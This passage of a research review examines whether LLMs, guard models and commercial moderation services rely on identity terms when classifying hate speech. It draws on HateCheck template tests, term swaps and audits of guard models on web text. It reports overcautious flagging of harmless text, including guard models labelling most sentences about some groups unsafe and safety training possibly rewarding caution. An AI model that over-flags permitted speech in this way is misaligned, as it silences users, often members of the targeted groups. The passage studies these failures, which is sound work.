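| All the tests succeed for every seed | Any remaining reliance is too small for these tests to detect, or occurs in contexts they don't cover |

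If some tests fail, attributions can help locate the cause. The tester can rank the words in the affected comments with an attribution method other than the one the penalty used, and look for substitutes for identity terms, such as "mosque".

A perfect result is stronger evidence when the test includes more sentences. HateCheck's two identity-term tests provide 45 sentences for each group. If no verdict changes in 45 sentences, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. With 300 sentences, the limit is about 1%. Even at that rate, on a site with 100,000 harmless comments that mention a group, swapping the identity term could change the verdict on about 1,000 of them. The result also applies only to the version tested, so the newspaper should repeat the tests after any further fine-tuning.

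## Whether large language models still depend on identity terms

A platform can now classify posts by prompting a general-purpose language model, without fine-tuning it on a corpus like Gab or Stormfront. Older classifiers usually learned to associate identity terms with hate speech during such fine-tuning, but a language model may have learned the same association elsewhere. Studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to disagree about how often this association still affects how posts are classified.

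### How these systems reach a verdict

A prompted language model reads the instruction and the post, then generates its answer one token at a time. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (November 2026), Wang and Song asked models for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a brief reason. The models generate the confidence as text too, so it may not match how often they are right. One model gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors.

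A developer can get a more direct score if the provider discloses the model's next-token probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a content moderation benchmark, gave models two options, (A) to flag a text and (B) not to, and used P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) as the score. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75, and the platform can again adjust a threshold.

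A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe according to a list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories of harm, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial". An "unsafe" label often has nothing to do with hate. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran guard models on 257,210 web sentences that four simpler filters had let through. Intellectual property or privacy accounted for 69% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" labels.

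Commercial moderation services return flags or scores, but the systems behind them vary. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Amazon's service uses BERT-based models. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's service as a separate classifier that the company also runs on the output of its own language models. Anthropic instead provides a moderation prompt for its general-purpose model, Claude.

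All of these systems could have learned to associate identity terms with hate. Pre-training text from the web probably includes many hateful posts about the groups these terms name, and Steed and colleagues' results for RoBERTa suggest that an association learned there can persist after fine-tuning. *xList-Hate* (2026), which proposes a checklist for classifying hate speech, attributes the biases of language models to their training data and to their alignment objectives, the behaviour that developers reward after pre-training. Rewarding caution could make a model more likely to label any sentence that names a minority as hateful, while rewarding correct answers on harmless mentions could have the opposite effect. Guard models also learn from labelled examples of harm, which may be as skewed as the older corpora.

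### The same sentence about seven groups

Wang and Song used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for all seven of the test's groups. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless. Each template has one sentence per group, for a total of 2,947 sentences. In September 2026, they ran all of HateCheck, including these sentences, through four models from Chinese companies.

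For each group g, they calculated the excess error:

Δ_g = average over templates t of [e_tg − (1/6) Σ e_th], where the sum covers the other six groups h

Here e_tg is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model misses the version about women in two of ten hateful templates, and also misses the version about immigrants in one of those two. The template it misses only for women contributes 1 − 0 = 1. The template it misses for both groups contributes 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, and the other eight contribute nothing. The excess for women is 1.83 / 10, or 18.3 percentage points.

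The table gives the results for hateful sentences about women, with 95% intervals. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on hateful cases and accuracy on harmless cases, across all of HateCheck.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates whose verdict depends on the group | Excess missed hate, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 10.5% | 8.3 points (5.4 to 11.2) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 6.2% | 4.4 points (2.3 to 6.6) |
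| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 2.2% | 1.6 points (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.9% | 0.6 points (−0.1 to 1.5) |

Hy4 missed the version about women in 30 of the 325 hateful templates and the version about immigrants in 15. Its excess rates imply about three misses for the other five groups combined. Only the identity term changes between versions, so these differences show that the model relies on it. In the classic false alarm, an identity term makes a classifier more likely to flag a harmless sentence, but here naming women makes the model less likely to flag an attack. Older classifiers also tended to score sentences about women lower than the same sentences about other groups.

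The models' stated reasons suggest how this happens. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" personal dislike of an individual, but it called the version about trans people hate speech. Hy4 missed the version about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, its reason for that version either denied that the sentence targeted a group or treated the hostility as personal, while its reason for at least one other group mentioned protected status. DeepSeek did the same in 9 of 16 templates. A model's stated reason may not be the cause of its verdict, so Wang and Song treat these reasons only as the model's stated criteria.

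Part of the gap may come from the templates. "That woman" and "women like you" are ordinary ways to refer to particular people, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to identity. A reader could reasonably judge "I really am just going to murder that woman" to be a threat against one person, although HateCheck labels it hateful. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which isn't ambiguous in this way. Nine of Hy4's 32 misses on sentences about women have altered spelling, so it probably failed on fewer than 32 distinct statements.

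### When the prompt defines hate speech

The models might have missed these sentences because the prompt didn't say which groups count as protected. Wang and Song repeated the test after adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4, from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek and from 1.6 to 1.5 for GLM.

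The definition clearly didn't close the gap for Hy4, but it may have narrowed it. The interval for DeepSeek's change runs from −4.1 to 0.5 points, so the true effect could range from removing almost all of the gap to widening it slightly.

The same definition made Hy4 worse on immigrants. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 attacks on immigrants that it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition did not mention immigrants. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A platform that adds a list of protected groups to its prompt should therefore also check how the model performs on groups the list leaves out.

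### Reclaimed slurs and false alarms

False positive rates differed much less between groups when the wording was the same. GLM's high rate on sentences about Black people came mostly from reclaimed slurs, which people use for their own group without hostility. HateCheck's 81 templates for such slurs are not among the 421 that share the same wording across groups. On those 421, GLM's excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8).

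Wang and Song attribute this remaining difference to reclaimed slurs too, but the shared templates don't contain any. The difference is based on at most five errors and could easily be chance. Four models and seven groups give 28 intervals, and one or two would be expected to exclude zero even if there were no real differences.

False alarms on reclaimed slurs still silence people, often members of the group the slur targets. Making a model less sensitive to "Black" or "gay" wouldn't prevent these false alarms, because the model has to recognise from the context that the writer is using the slur without hostility.

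Excess error can't show whether a model treats every group name as a sign of hate, because the seven values always add up to zero. The overall accuracy makes such a fault unlikely here. With a balanced accuracy of 95.3%, MiniMax flagged at most 9.4% of HateCheck's harmless cases, even if it caught every hateful one. The BERT model that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2020 flagged most neutral mentions of a group.

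Many of the remaining false alarms don't involve a protected group. All four models misclassified the same 26 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. Of these, 24 insult or threaten an individual or a target that is not a protected group, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such sentences non-hateful, but the models apparently apply a broader definition of hate speech.

These results are encouraging for short, plain sentences. But HateCheck has been public for years, so the models may have trained on its sentences or similar ones.

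### Moderation services on fixed sentences

Moderation services still depended on some identity terms in tests with fixed wording. Proebsting and colleagues ran five services on the template sentences of Dixon and colleagues and divided the false positive rate for each group by the overall rate. For Perspective, which returns scores, they used the ratio of median scores on harmless sentences instead. A value of 1 means the service treats sentences about the group like the average sentence.

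| Group named in the sentence | Perspective | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Anthropic's prompt for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBT people | 3.60 | 3.59 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Straight people | 2.28 | 1.83 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Disabled people | 2.92 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Non-Christian religions | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Non-white people | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| White people | 1.29 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 5.15 |

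OpenAI had trained its service on similar templates, which probably explains the zeros. The training evidently failed for sexual orientation terms, which appear in about a quarter of the sentences but account for roughly four-fifths of the service's false flags. "Straight" also has a high ratio, so the service may be flagging the subject of sexuality rather than mentions of a minority. On the other datasets, services tended to flag both LGBT and straight content as sexual.

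The ratios don't show how common the errors are. A ratio of 3.59 could mean an error rate of 36% compared with 10%, or 0.36% compared with 0.1%. The errors also don't always disadvantage minorities, as Claude's ratio for white people shows.

Hartmann and colleagues measured the effect of identity terms on scores directly by replacing 34 neutral terms for minorities with terms for the corresponding majority. They used 25,738 sentence pairs from the same templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service and both datasets. Most other minority terms also raised it, though the effect was small for women and Black people, and terms for Latinx people often lowered it. Amazon's service had the largest effects, for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's seemed the least biased.

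The swaps also showed that a high false positive rate does not always come from the identity term itself. Google's service had extreme false positive rates on texts about several groups, but replacing the terms that refer to Muslims had a smaller effect than those rates would suggest. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" caused the false positives.

Systems also differ in which groups they protect. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with a group and a hateful phrase, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*. The systems agreed more closely on groups defined by sexual orientation, race or gender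 than on those defined by education, interest or class. The differences between systems concern how severely they judge an attack, so they resemble the missed hate against women more than false alarms on harmless mentions.

### False alarms on ordinary text

The same services produced a different pattern on ordinary text. Proebsting and colleagues also tested them on about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and 23,722 longer texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for viewers aged 13 or 14.

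In a regression that controlled for length, slurs and the type of dataset, most of the nine identity groups were associated with more false positives. For harmless texts about non-Christian religions, the odds of a false flag were 3.1 times as high with OpenAI's service, 3.8 times with Anthropic's prompt and 5.4 times with Llama Guard. But all three flagged template sentences about this group less often than average, so the religious terms alone probably don't explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because every template sentence names some group, while many ordinary texts name none.

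Subject matter is one likely explanation. Of 50 comments that OpenAI's service had wrongly flagged, 42 were political. In the sample from the longer texts, 29 of 50 involved violence. Anthropic's prompt flagged about 25% of the harmless longer texts about men, compared with 8% overall, and violent plots may account for much of that gap. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since 23 of the 50 comments expressed bias against a named group even though the dataset classed them as harmless.

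Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, also found that politics mattered more than race or gender. Roughly half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive words. To find out what else might be responsible, they asked three older models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B) to imagine who had written each short comment and in what situation. They then used text embeddings to measure whether a topic was closer to the imagined scenario than to the comment:

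I = share of comments where the topic is closer to the scenario − share where it is closer to the comment

If the scenario is closer in 70% of cases and the comment in 30%, the index is 0.4. The researchers compared the index for false positives with the index for harmless comments that the model had judged correctly. The difference was large for politics, debate and conspiracy, and close to zero for Black people.

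They tested the effect on verdicts by putting a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments. Compared with a neutral introduction, saying that the comment came from a discussion about politics raised the false positive rate by 0.3 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.6 for Llama. Mentioning Republicans raised it by up to 1.2 points. These effects are real but small. None of the introductions named a race, religion or gender. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest associations in its imagined scenarios but the smallest shift for politics, so the scenarios poorly predict how much a topic changes verdicts.

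Guard models had much larger gaps in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, who tested three guards and four filters of the kind developers use to clean training data. The test sentences came from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The table gives the percentage that each guard flagged.

| People mentioned | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
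| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Central Americans | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

These rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans and 76.8% of those about transgender people. The guards may therefore have been reacting to sexual content that happened to appear with these groups in the sample. Determining how much the identity terms contributed would require versions of the same sentences about other groups.

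Two students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the guards flagged. This figure can't be read as a false positive rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guards disagreed. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, rather than judging whether it broke a guard's rules.

Becker and colleagues reran the HateBench benchmark and counted 508 false alarms by Perspective on texts about gay people. They blame their choice of thresholds, but this does not fit their results for other detectors well. They lowered the threshold most for a BERT model trained on HateXplain, the only detector without the problem, and greatly raised the threshold for an OpenAI service that had the problem. The count is also implausibly high for one group, so a mistake in grouping or labelling seems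 at least as likely.

Their rerun contains better evidence about language models. They used GPT-5-mini as a judge to label 7,838 texts that language models had written in response to prompts about identity groups. People had already labelled the same texts. GPT-5-mini called about 18% of the harmless texts hateful, a substantial rate of false alarms for a fairly recent model, and missed about 7% of the hateful ones. Its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians, but 0.76 for those about Black people and 0.75 for those about Asian people. However, the texts differ from group to group, and F1 also depends on how many of them are hateful.

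False alarm rates vary widely between models. Hu tested them on seven safety benchmarks, using about 200 texts from each, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. OpenAI's newer gpt-5.4-mini flagged 10% and missed 19%. The benchmarks include harmless statements about groups, attempts to defeat safeguards, and everyday moral questions, so a high false alarm rate doesn't by itself indicate reliance on identity terms. Option (A) always meant "flag", so a preference for the first option could also have inflated Llama's rate.

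### How far the results conflict

The results conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they answer different questions.

| Study | Systems | Same wording for every group? | Main finding about groups or topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Song | Four language models, 2026 | Yes | Two models miss more hate against women, and false alarms differ little |
| Proebsting and colleagues, templates | Five services | Yes | Perspective and OpenAI react strongly to terms for sexual orientation |
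| Hartmann and colleagues, swaps | Five services, 2024 | Yes | Most minority terms raise scores, especially LGBTQIA+ ones |
| Proebsting and colleagues, ordinary text | Five services | No | Most groups have more false alarms, especially non-Christian religions |
| Stranisci and colleagues | Three guards and four filters | No | Guards flag more text about women, transgender people and Central Americans |
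| Becker and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | One language model | No | Accuracy is lower on texts about Black and Asian people |
| Wang, Yu and colleagues | Three older language models | Yes, apart from the introduction | Political framing slightly raises false alarms |

The studies with fixed wording still disagree about false alarms, most likely because they tested different systems. Hartmann and colleagues audited services that were mostly classifiers trained for moderation, some of them years old, while Wang and Song used general-purpose models from 2026. The choice of measure also matters, because a higher score doesn't always change the verdict, and Hartmann and colleagues compared scores while Wang and Song counted wrong verdicts.

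The studies of ordinary text are consistent with the favourable HateCheck results, because a model may handle "I live with two Muslims" correctly and still flag a heated but harmless argument about religion and politics. To find out whether the word "Muslim" contributes to that error, a tester would have to change the group named in the argument and keep the rest of the wording the same. The swaps in HateXplain posts did this for the 2024 services, but for newer language models, most of the evidence from tests that change only the group comes from short sentences.

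### What prompting and safety training change

Adding a definition to the prompt can change which groups a model protects, as it did for immigrants, but the model may not apply the definition to every group on the list. Changing the format of the question had less effect. GPT-4o's false positives were split about evenly between comments with and without offensive words, whether Wang, Yu and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer or a rating from 1 to 5.

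Reasoning before answering may have a larger effect. Hu also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained to reason before it answered. It flagged 17% of the harmless texts, compared with 85% for the ordinary model, but missed 21% of the harmful ones, compared with 8%. Overall, it balanced the two kinds of error much better. Because the models differed in both their training and how they reached an answer, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't show whether the reasoning model relied less on identity terms.

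In Hu's benchmark, models trained for moderation produced fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but several missed more of the harmful text that fell outside their documented coverage. Judging by OpenAI's service, training on templates can almost eliminate false flags for many identity terms in similar sentences but do little to reduce them for other terms.

The effect of safety training is harder to isolate. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared models with strong safety training to "uncensored" models with little of it. The safety-trained models detected hate speech more accurately (69.0% against 64.1%), and their classifications changed less when the prompt gave them a political persona. But performance differed greatly between target groups. The two sets of models may also differ in more than their safety training, and Selvaganapathy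 and Nasim caution against attributing the results to alignment alone.
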